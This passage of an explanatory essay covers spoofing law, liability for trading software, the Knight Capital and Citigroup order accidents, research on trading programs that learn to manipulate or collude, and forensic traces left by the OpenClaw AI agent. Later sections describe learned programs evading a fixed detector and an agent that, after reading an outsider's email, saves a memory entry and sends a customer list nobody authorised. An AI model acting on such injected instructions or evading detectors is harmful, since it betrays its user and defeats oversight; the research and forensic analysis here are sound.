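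The distinction is harder to apply than the ruling suggests, because every trader who leaves an order in the book will cancel it under some conditions. A market maker cancels when news makes the price wrong but is otherwise willing to trade, whereas a spoofer wants the order to stay open only while nobody trades with it. The best evidence is therefore what the trader or program did when a trade became likely and nothing else had changed. This makes the rules for what a program does when the price approaches its order, or when the order is partly filled, especially important.

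A trader can be guilty of wire fraud without knowing that his conduct was illegal. Christopher Jordan, a former JPMorgan trader whose appeal the court decided along with Smith's, admitted to an FBI agent that he had placed orders he meant to cancel, but said he hadn't thought it was wrong. The court held that his belief was irrelevant to the charge.

Appeal courts ask only whether a rational jury could have convicted, a hurdle Kirsch called "nearly insurmountable" for a defendant. The jury in Smith and Nowak's trial deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before convicting them, so the evidence of intent was evidently less obvious to the jurors than it appears in the opinion.

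### Enforcement since the Smith ruling

The legal test has stayed the same since August 2025, but the CFTC has changed how it describes its priorities. David Miller, its enforcement director, said in March 2026 that the "era of regulation by enforcement is over", meaning that the agency would no longer use individual cases to make policy. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reported that spoofing remained in one of his five priority areas.

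In May the agency settled with Sidney Lebental, who had run a trading desk at a global bank's New York office, over trades made almost seven years earlier. It alleged that he had spoofed about 50 times in 2019, mostly in Treasury bond futures, to get better prices in related futures and in the bonds themselves (Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026)). He agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop trading commodity interests for a month, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

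### Europe's test of misleading effects

In Europe a regulator can act without proving that a trader planned to cancel an order. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Regulators consider, among other indicators, how far orders change the visible order book before they are cancelled unfilled. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator formally accepts, but regulators have accepted few such practices.

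Firm A, for example, offered 4,500 shares, bought 200 and then cancelled the offer. US prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the firm never wanted to sell the 4,500. The FCA could instead argue, even without emails or code, that the offer was likely to mislead other traders about supply. The difference would matter most if two programs on separate desks had produced the pattern by accident, because the firm's orders could have misled the market even if nobody there intended it.

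The effect-based rules mostly lead to fines and trading bans rather than criminal punishment. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation only when it is intentional, and Britain's criminal offence of creating a misleading impression also requires intent. Both approaches can apply to the same conduct. Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) notes that Coscia settled with the FCA and the CFTC and also faced a criminal trial. That was before the current regulation applied.

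Purpose still matters under the European test because it affects whether a signal was false. If Firm A's client really wanted to sell 4,500 shares and then cancelled the order, the offer gave other traders accurate information until then. A regulator cannot treat every order that might move the price as misleading, since honest orders can move it too.

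## Who answers for a program: the trader, the programmer or the firm?

Navinder Sarao and Michael Coscia each chose the rules for his trading program, ran it and kept the profit. In a larger firm, one person may choose the rules, another write the code and a third run the program, while the firm keeps most of the money. Authorities can then pursue the trader for spoofing, the programmer for helping, or the firm for its employees' conduct or its own poor controls.

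### The programmer who built Sarao's software

Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a Chicago company with up to four software developers. Prosecutors charged him in January 2018, and he was later indicted on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. He had not placed any of the orders. The law firm Perkins Coie noted in *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) that the Department of Justice had previously prosecuted only traders for crimes based on spoofing.

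Edge built the "back of queue" function that Sarao later admitted using. An FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jitesh Thakkar* (2018) traces the work through emails. In October 2011 Sarao told Thakkar that he already had such a function, but that its constant one-contract changes "started to look a little strange", so he wanted the new program to react only to larger arrivals. Thakkar's November specification described an order that would keep switching between 299 and 300 contracts. According to the CFTC, the specified program would also cancel the rest of a partly filled order, but only if the user had ticked the "back of the book" box. Edge's January 2012 contract included the remark "he doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", meaning Sarao did not want those orders to trade.

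Prosecutors also had evidence that Thakkar knew about spoofing. In March 2012 he joined a CFTC subcommittee on automated trading, and a presentation with his name on it from that May listed "Spoofing [illegal under Dodd-Frank]". He had delivered the first version of the program before he joined, but he kept working on it until 2015. When Sarao complained in October 2012 that his orders were not cancelling after the first fill, Thakkar tested the feature himself.

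Other evidence was ambiguous. The day after sending the contract, Thakkar forwarded Sarao a document with the same remark about not being hit and a request to explain it in detail, so Edge may not have understood its purpose. Thakkar also reserved the right to sell the software to other traders and later complained that Sarao had not helped him do so. He would probably have been more discreet if he had believed the tool was illegal.

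The trial began on 1 April 2019, with Sarao as the main prosecution witness. He said he was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But he admitted that they had never agreed to spoof and that he alone had decided when to place and cancel orders. On 4 April Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because prosecutors had not shown an agreement. The jury still had to decide whether Thakkar had aided Sarao's spoofing, which depended on what Thakkar knew.

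Thakkar's lawyers compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. The comparison is weak because a phone seller does not build the phone to one customer's specifications. The lawyers also argued that the program had legitimate uses, such as "fill and kill" orders, which trade as much as possible immediately and cancel the rest. Such orders might explain the program's rule about partial fills, but not its repeated moves to the back of the queue.

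Gettleman called the remaining case "thin". He had also refused to give the jury a "wilful blindness" instruction, which would have let jurors treat deliberately ignoring a highly probable fact as knowledge of it. On 9 April he declared a mistrial after the jury deadlocked, with ten of twelve favouring acquittal. Prosecutors moved to drop the case two weeks later, as Perkins Coie reported in *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

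The CFTC had sued both Thakkar and Edge. Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*, reports that under the settlement the agency permanently dropped its claims against Thakkar, and Edge agreed to pay $72,600. This was its $24,200 fee plus a penalty of twice that amount. The court's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) states that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof, but Edge neither admitted nor denied this.

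The CFTC's enforcement director, James McDonald, said in *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) that the case established that companies could be liable for aiding spoofing. The case is a weak precedent, because Edge was closing down and no judge ruled on contested facts. A columnist nevertheless warned in WatersTechnology's *The Jitesh Thakkar Case* that such cases would discourage developers of financial software.

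A programmer's risk seems to depend more on what the customer has said about the code than on what the code does, but even that is not a reliable guide. Jeremiah Park had heard Coscia ask for something "like a decoy", but prosecutors never charged him and later explained that he had not known Coscia intended wrongdoing. Without a wilful-blindness jury instruction, a programmer may also be safer not asking what an odd feature is for, which is a poor incentive.

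### What a firm owes for its employees and its controls

US commodities law treats anything an employee or other agent does within the scope of the job as the company's own act. The CFTC can therefore hold a firm liable for spoofing without proving that its managers knew about it. In a 2019 settlement, the CFTC (2019) ordered Tower Research Capital to pay $67.4 million, then a record for spoofing, because three former traders had spoofed thousands of times. Reporting the trader does not remove the liability. The CFTC held Tanius liable even though the firm had dismissed a trader and told the agency about him, according to Law Street Media's *CFTC Orders California Trader and Puppet Firm to Pay $750K for Spoofing*.

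This kind of liability still requires somebody to have spoofed. If Firm A's bid for 200 shares and its offer of 4,500 came from programs run by two different desks, and each desk had an honest reason for its order, no employee committed an offence that the law could attribute to the firm.

The CFTC's Regulation 166.3 separately requires registered firms to "diligently supervise" their employees and agents (Johnson, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*). The agency can use the rule against a firm even when it cannot prove that a trader intended to spoof, according to Risk.net's *CFTC puts new spin on spoofing cases*.

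In May 2024 the CFTC (2024) ordered J.P. Morgan to pay $200 million because its surveillance systems had missed billions of client orders on one exchange. When the bank settled a spoofing case in 2020, it told the agency that it had improved its ability to detect spoofing. The bank said it did not learn of the gaps until 2021, according to the order. The agency did not have to show that anyone had used the missing orders to manipulate a market. British firms have a similar duty to look for market abuse, and in a *Final Notice* (2022) the FCA fined Citigroup's London brokerage £12.6 million for breaching it.

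Firms must also prevent accidents. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to keep controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Each broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. At 8:01 a.m. New York time on 1 August 2012, one of its systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

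The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years. Power Peg was a function in Knight's order router, a program that splits each customer order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A counter stopped the function once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

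In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

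Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

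Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC called Knight's violations "willful", which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Knight had been warned the previous October, when a desk accidentally used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders.

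### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday in 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the trader had created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

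The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the error. The trader checked a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

At 8:56 a.m. London time, a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override, and they removed $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode all the others without reading them. Another box then showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

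| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Mistaken order | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, and further controls suspended most of the order, which is why so little of it traded. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

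The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position in another system and cancelled the order at 9:10:30. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the problem at 9:31.

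Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, and the same block in London would have stopped the whole sale. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) treats the failures as especially serious because the regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

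### How to tell a malfunction from misconduct

Neither regulator accused anyone of manipulation, and the FCA said the Citigroup order was not deliberate. Both accidents differ from Sarao's layering in who gained, whether the conduct continued, and whether a fault explains it.

| | Knight | Citigroup | Sarao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | Lost over $460 million | Lost $48 million | Gained at least $12.9 million |
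| Duration | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes | More than 400 trading days |
| Fault | Old code on one server | Number in the wrong field | None, since the program did what he had asked for |

A loss suggests an accident but does not prove one, since manipulators can lose money too. Firms can also profit from faulty orders. *SEC Settles Proceedings Against High Frequency Trader for Market Structure Rule Violations* (Lumb, 2015) describes an SEC case against Latour Trading for breaking the market access rule and another trading rule, not for manipulation. Latour's orders earned it trades and exchange rebates that it should not have received. It paid a $5 million penalty and gave up more than $3 million in profits, rebates and interest.

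Repeated behaviour also needs careful interpretation, because a faulty program can make the same mistake millions of times in a morning. It is more revealing when someone could have noticed the behaviour and let it continue. The Citigroup trader cancelled the order within minutes of noticing it, whereas Sarao complained to Thakkar when his program failed to cancel orders.

A fault that accounts for the orders in detail is the best evidence of an accident. Knight's staff unintentionally tested such an explanation when they removed the new code from seven working servers, which then began to misbehave like the faulty one. At Citigroup, multiplying the mistyped number by the index price gives roughly the size of the order. A trader who blames a bug should be able to point to one that would have produced the suspicious orders, not just any error in the code. Even if the bug is real, it can be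 misconduct to discover it and leave it running because it makes money.

### Do good rules on controls make intent unnecessary?

Regulators punished both firms without having to prove what anyone intended, so they could arguably do the same in every case. Missing controls are much easier to prove than a trader's state of mind. Investigators could check, for example, whether Knight had a limit connected to its router. The firm is also best placed to prevent the harm, and one control can guard against both mistakes and dishonesty. The FCA noted that the block missing in London would also have reduced the risk of someone deliberately abusing the system.

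One objection is that after any accident, an investigator can name a control that would have prevented it. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The objection is weaker when the missing control was easy to add or already in use elsewhere, as in both of these cases. A second technician could have found the server that Knight missed, and Citigroup could have copied a block it already used in New York.

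The rules on controls also have limited reach. Regulation 166.3 applies only to firms registered with the CFTC, and Edge was never registered. Limits on the size and price of orders would not have stopped Firm A, since each of its three orders was for only 1,500 shares. Catching those orders would take surveillance for spoofing, and analysts would again have to judge the purpose of the orders.

Some supervision claims still require proof of intent. In its complaint against the energy trading firm Logista, the CFTC (2023) alleged that the firm had failed to prevent its chief executive from spoofing. To win on that claim, the agency would have had to show that he had spoofed. The claim ended when the agency dropped the whole case.

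Liability for controls is a good basis for deciding whether a firm should pay, but a poor one for punishing individuals. Coscia's programs earned him a few tens of dollars at a time, and he went to prison for three years. The Citigroup trader's mistake coincided with a 4% fall in European shares. If intent did not matter, the trader would seem to deserve the longer sentence.

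## Can a program that learned its own strategy have intent?

Michael Coscia told his programmer what he wanted, and Navinder Sarao described each feature of his program by email. Suppose instead that Firm A trains a program only to make money. Training in a simulator reinforces whatever earns the most, and the program ends up offering 4,500 shares for sale whenever it has 200 to buy. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it. No email states a purpose, and the code contains no readable rule about when to cancel orders, only thousands of numbers adjusted during training. US law punishes placing orders with the intent to cancel them, but it is unclear whose intent that would be in this case.

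### Programs that learned to manipulate

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program could find a manipulative strategy that its builder had never described. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, who based their prices on a mix of the share's value, its recent trend and chance. Mizuta searched for profitable strategies with a genetic algorithm, which works like natural selection. Each candidate strategy was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm tried 10,000 lists at a time, kept the 400 most profitable, replaced the rest with mixtures and random variations, and repeated this 1,500 times.

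The winning list was a "pump and dump". The program bought heavily at first, which pushed the price up. Traders who followed the trend kept the price rising after the program had almost stopped buying, and the program then sold its shares at the higher price. Mizuta also ran the search with prices that did not respond to the program's trades, as in a backtest, where a firm tests a strategy on historical data. This time the program simply bought shares when they were cheap. A program can learn to move prices only if its trades affect prices during training, so investigators should find out how a firm trained it. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, so the result shows that manipulation can emerge but not how often it would.

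A pump and dump works through real trades. In 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked whether a program could also learn to mislead others with orders. Their program is a market maker with seven possible actions. It can place a small or large limit order on either side, buy or sell immediately, or do nothing. Limit orders expire before the next step. No single action is spoofing, and the program's reward at each step is

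$$\text{change in wealth} - \alpha q^2$$

where $q$ is the number of shares the program holds or owes, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the firm dislikes the risk of holding them.

Cartea and his co-authors studied Nasdaq order book data from April 2023 for six companies. They called a book buy-heavy if the best bid had more than twice as many shares as the best offer, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. A sell order for Apple shares at the best offer had about a 10% chance of trading within one second in a sell-heavy book and 19% in a buy-heavy one. For Cisco, the chances were 0.9% and 3.8%. A market maker with shares to sell can therefore improve its chances of selling them quickly by first placing a large buy order.

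They proved that if these probabilities meet certain conditions, any program that learns the most profitable strategy will use this trick for some values of $\alpha$. All six order books met the conditions. Manipulation was profitable more often when $\alpha$ was low, so a manager who lowers it just to let the program hold more shares may also make manipulation more likely.

This is a mathematical result about the best strategy, and no program traded on Nasdaq. The model also makes manipulation look easier than it is by assuming that at most one unit of a large order can trade and, in the main version, that a large order always tilts the book. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed the second assumption, manipulation could still be profitable for some stocks if the order tilted the book only half the time. For Cisco and Intel, the minimum was 80 to 96% of the time, depending on how often the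 program acted.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program to trade in a simulated market using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by rewarding it for good results. A trade of $v$ shares moved the price in proportion to $v^{0.1}$. If buying one share raised the price by 1 unit, buying 20 shares one at a time raised it by 20 units, while selling all 20 at once lowered it by only 1.35. After 500 practice rounds, the program bought steadily for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one. It made a small average profit when volatility was low or moderate, but no method the researchers tried made a reliable profit when volatility was high.

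The program discovered less than this suggests, because the simulator forced it to sell at the end and the reward formula favoured buying at every earlier step. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed a sign in the formula, the program sold first.

Programs may also learn to help each other. When Cartea and colleagues put two market makers in the same simulated market, each sometimes benefited from the other's large orders, and manipulation became more frequent with some starting positions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found that simulated speculators similarly learned to earn the profits of a cartel without any agreement or communication, so an investigator would find no messages between the firms.

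### Who would be liable?

Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who warned of a gap in US law. Someone who builds a trading program without meaning it to manipulate the market may not be liable if it does. If no employee spoofed, the firm may not be liable for spoofing either, though the CFTC could still accuse a registered firm of poor supervision.

In 2018 the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that the law's tests of intent fail when not even a program's makers can explain its decisions. He proposed a sliding scale. Courts would keep the usual tests when people supervise a program or can see how it reaches its decisions, and relax them when an owner lets an opaque program act unsupervised. He opposed strict liability, which makes an owner pay for harm regardless of fault, because the owner of an opaque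 program often cannot foresee the harm.

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) raised the same problem for market abuse law, which assumes a human with intentions. Europe's ban on misleading signals partly solves this, since regulators do not have to prove intent. But *AI trading and the limits of the EU MAR enforcement regime* argues that EU law still fails to make wrongdoers bear the costs of manipulation by AI. Regulators have to detect the manipulation across many separate markets and then decide who is responsible for a program that teaches itself.

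Strict liability would give firms a strong reason to test their programs. Bathaee's objection to it is weaker now that researchers have published conditions under which manipulation is profitable. Purpose would still matter, as it does under Europe's rules, because an offer to sell does not mislead anyone if a client really wants to sell.

Mizuta suggests requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. EU rules already require firms to test that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways. Builders could train a program to avoid conduct that a detector would flag. As a step towards this, *Learning Not to Spoof (2023)* describes a simulated market in which a ready-made spoofing strategy reliably makes money, so that it can supply examples for a detector. But a program trained against a detector might learn only to evade it, as the automated searches in *TradeGauntlet*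 evaded its fixed rules.

People also make decisions about a program after it has been trained. If surveillance staff warn a manager about the program's orders and the manager leaves it running because it is profitable, the manager's intent becomes an issue, as it would if the program had a known bug. Prosecutors would then have emails and meeting records to examine, even though nobody designed the strategy.

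### Defining the purpose of an order

Several researchers have defined intent in terms of what an actor would do if circumstances were different. This suits a program that cannot reliably explain itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. If you would have been just as happy to skip an action as long as some outcome still happened, that outcome was your reason for acting. In simplified notation, outcome $X$ is a reason for action $a$ if there is an alternative $a'$ for which

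$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', X = X_a] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

Here $U$ is what the actor is trying to maximise, $\mathbb{E}$ means its expected value, and $X_a$ is how $X$ would have turned out under action $a$. If several outcomes together satisfy the condition, only the smallest such set counts.

Suppose Firm A's bid for 200 shares has a 10% chance of trading by itself and a 60% chance if the program also offers 4,500 shares. Buying at $10.00 instead of $10.02 saves $4. There is a 1% chance that somebody buys the 4,500 shares, which would cost the firm $45.

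| Situation | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Program places both orders | 0.60 × $4 − 0.01 × $45 = $1.95 |
| Program places only the bid | 0.10 × $4 = $0.40 |
| Only the bid, but others react as if both were there | 0.60 × $4 = $2.40 |
| Only the bid, but the same 1% chance of selling 4,500 shares | $0.40 − $0.45 = −$0.05 |

If the reaction is guaranteed, the program does better without the large order ($2.40 against $1.95), so the reaction is a reason for placing it. If the chance of a sale is guaranteed instead, the program does worse without the order (−$0.05), so selling the shares is not a reason.

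Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then define the intended result as the best one the actor considers possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) objects that the best result may depend on luck. Firm A's program might gain most if bad news arrived just after its offer. The program can't cause bad news, but under the earlier definition it would intend other traders to sell only in that case. The paper instead counts every result that gives the actor a reason to act as intended. This definition is clearly better for spoofing because it includes the ordinary reaction to a spoof order.

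In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) defines intent in terms that a court could apply to any kind of AI. An actor directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), covers oblique intent, the criminal lawyer's term for cases where an actor does not aim at a side effect but foresees it as almost certain. An investigator can apply this definition without knowing what the program was maximising.

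Oblique intent would be a bad test for spoofing. Honest fast traders can foresee that they will cancel almost any order they place, so by this standard most of them would be spoofers. The test has to depend on why the program placed the order.

### Two replays

An investigator who has the program and a good simulator can turn the definition into two experiments. In the first, nobody can trade with the large order, and in the second, people can trade with it but its presence does not change what they do. The table compares the expected gain from placing the large order with the gain from leaving it out.

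The first row uses the numbers above. In the second, the program has no bid of its own and offers 4,500 shares for a client, with a 50% chance of selling them and earning the firm $45. In the third, the program has both the client's order and a bid of its own.

| Program | If the large order cannot trade | If others cannot react to it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Gains $2.00, so still places it | Loses $0.45, so stops |
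| Selling for a client | Gains nothing, so stops | Gains $22.50, so still places it |
| Both | Gains $2.00, so still places it | Gains $22.50, so still places it |

The program first has to learn that the simulated market has changed. A trained program chooses its orders from what it can observe, and nothing in the order book shows that an order cannot trade. If the program were only restarted in the changed simulator, it would place the order in both experiments, whatever the order was for.

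One solution is to keep training copies of the program in each altered market and see which of them stop placing the order. Mizuta's comparison was close to the second experiment, since the pump and dump disappeared when prices could not respond. The investigator should also train some copies in the unaltered market, because extra training alone might change their behaviour. Training is partly random, so each market would need several copies.

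Some programs instead store an estimate of how much each action will earn, which an investigator can examine without retraining. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) uses a similar calculation to infer a market maker's preferences. It compares the market maker's expected future payoff if the large order trades with the payoff if it does not. The paper classifies the manipulation as spoofing if the market maker does better when the order does not trade. Comparing payoffs is easier than retraining, but the investigator still has to show that the order was useful because it misled others.

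Clear results from both experiments could show that the program placed its orders because of how other traders would react, which is probably as close as a program comes to having intent. To convict anyone, prosecutors would still have to show that a person knew what the program was doing and wanted it to continue.

### Where the replays fail

The third program in the table places its large order in both experiments, because either of its purposes is reason enough. This isn't spoofing under US law if the program really is trying to sell for the client, even though the firm also benefits from the effect on other traders. But a malfunctioning program can also place its orders in both experiments. Knight Capital's old code would have kept sending orders whether or not they could trade and whether or not anyone reacted.

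A program may also stop in both experiments. García Arenas found cases in which a market maker places a large buy order and does better if part of it trades. The market maker then owns an extra share, which it can sell more quickly because the order has made the book buy-heavy. If the strategy needs both the purchase and the market's reaction, blocking either one makes it unprofitable. In 2023 Cartea and colleagues counted such cases as spoofing, but García Arenas now treats them as a separate kind of manipulation. The US ban on spoofing may not cover them, since the market maker wants part of the order to trade.

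García Arenas considers the objection that this is just ordinary market making. He answers that an honest market maker in his model would have no reason to place a large order, because at most one unit of it can trade. In a real market, more of the order could trade, so an honest firm might have a reason to place it.

The second experiment also depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces other traders' reactions, which is hard to measure. Tsaknaki and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of trades on prices from simulated data, using the correct formula. The formula's true exponent was 0.1, but at moderate volatility they estimated 0.79 from 500 large orders and 0.48 from 5,000. The closer the exponent is to 1, the less a trader gains by buying gradually and selling all at once. An investigator who relied on these estimates would build a simulator in which manipulation is barely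 profitable, and might conclude that a manipulative program was innocent. The effect is even harder to estimate in real markets, because nobody knows the correct formula.

Finally, if the program keeps learning as it trades, investigators may obtain a different version from the one that placed the suspicious orders. Other traders adapt too, so a simulator built from this year's data may not reproduce how they reacted last year. Investigators therefore need a copy of the program from the day of the orders and market data from the same period. A firm that retrains its program after the first complaint may stop the manipulation, but unless it keeps the old version, nobody can run either experiment on the program that placed the orders.

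## What traces does an AI agent leave behind?

A trading program that learned its own strategy leaves behind its orders and, if the firm kept one, a copy of the program. An AI agent also leaves a lot of text, including the instructions it received, the notes it saved and often its reasons for each action. Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw, the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, shows how much of this text an investigator can recover.

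OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's computer. People send it requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can run commands, control a web browser, send emails and manage a calendar. The language model usually runs on a provider's servers, but the agent acts and stores most of its records on the user's machine.

### Comparing disk images

Gruber and Hilgert read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk they could copy to a file. They copied the disk before installing OpenClaw and after each of a series of actions, such as setting up the agent, sending it text and voice messages, and having it add calendar events or start helper agents.

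Software compared each copy with the one before it and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the operating system's routine changes, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had told the agent. They knew what had happened between any two copies, so they could match each change to an action. In a real case an investigator has only the final disk, but can use Gruber and Hilgert's catalogue to find and interpret the same files.

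Nearly everything OpenClaw left behind was in one hidden folder. The most useful files were the transcripts, which contain one line per event. Each line includes an identifier for its event and the identifier of the event it follows, so an investigator can establish the sequence without relying on clocks. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from an index but leaves the contents on the disk.

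The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists thirty similar projects written in nine programming languages. Files from these projects may have different names and formats. The projects are more likely to leave the same kinds of evidence than to store it in the same locations.

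### Five groups of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sorted what they found into reasoning, configuration, memory, communication and actions.

The main evidence of an agent's reasoning is the "thinking" blocks in the transcript, which may describe how the model understood a request, which alternatives it considered and why it chose a particular tool.

A settings file lists the agent's model, message channels and permissions. OpenClaw keeps earlier versions of this file as backups, so an investigator can open the last one from before an incident to see roughly what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

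The agent's memory includes a plain text file of saved facts, which OpenClaw adds to the instructions it sends to the model. A bad entry can therefore affect what the agent does weeks later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned entries in a shared memory looked like a fault in the model.

Communication records show who contacted the agent. A stored Telegram message, for example, can include the time and the sender's display name, username and account number. An investigator can't assume that the user knew about everything in the transcript, because with some models OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls.

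Each action appears as a tool call and a result that share an identifier. The result contains the output and shows whether there was an error. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested never succeeded. An investigator who read only the requests would have counted those 40 changes as made.

### From a tool call back to its origin

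Suppose a shop owner discovers that her OpenClaw agent emailed her customer list to a marketing firm at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. An investigator working backwards through the records might find the following.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Tool result | Email sent without error |
| Tool call | Send the sales figures and the customer list to the firm |
| Reasoning | The weekly report is due, and the firm needs customer details |
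| Scheduled job | Send the firm a report every Tuesday at 2 a.m. |
| Memory entry | The firm needs customer details with each report |
| User message | A request, two weeks earlier, to send the firm weekly sales figures |

The owner asked for the sales figures but not the customer list. To find out where the memory entry came from, the investigator searches older transcripts for the tool call that wrote it. The investigator finds that the agent saved the entry just after reading an email in which the marketing firm asked for customer details.

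Gruber and Hilgert propose classifying each action on a scale of autonomy:

- directly instructed by the user
- interpreted from an ambiguous instruction
- initiated by the agent itself
- indeterminate

The owner had directly instructed the agent to send the sales figures, although the owner was asleep when it sent them. Sending the customer list is harder to classify because the request came from an outsider, and the scale has no level for such requests. This is a serious omission because attackers can hide instructions in web pages and documents that an agent reads. An investigator should record who an instruction came from as well as how closely the agent followed it.

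The label on a message can also mislead readers about who wrote it. When OpenClaw starts a helper agent, the main agent writes the helper's task, which appears in the helper's transcript as a user message. Someone who read only that transcript might blame the owner for an instruction she never gave.

Without the agent's files, an investigator could not apply the scale. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that an outside observer can never tell whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own, because its owner could have privately asked for that exact post.

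Researchers disagree about how far the files solve this problem. Gruber and Hilgert think an investigator can often reconstruct the chain from a request to an action. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of evidence from AI systems, concludes that established techniques can show what an AI system did, but that linking its actions to a user's input requires new ones. Both positions are reasonable, because the transcript shows the sequence of events and the reasons the model gave, but does not prove that the memory entry caused the agent to send the customer list.

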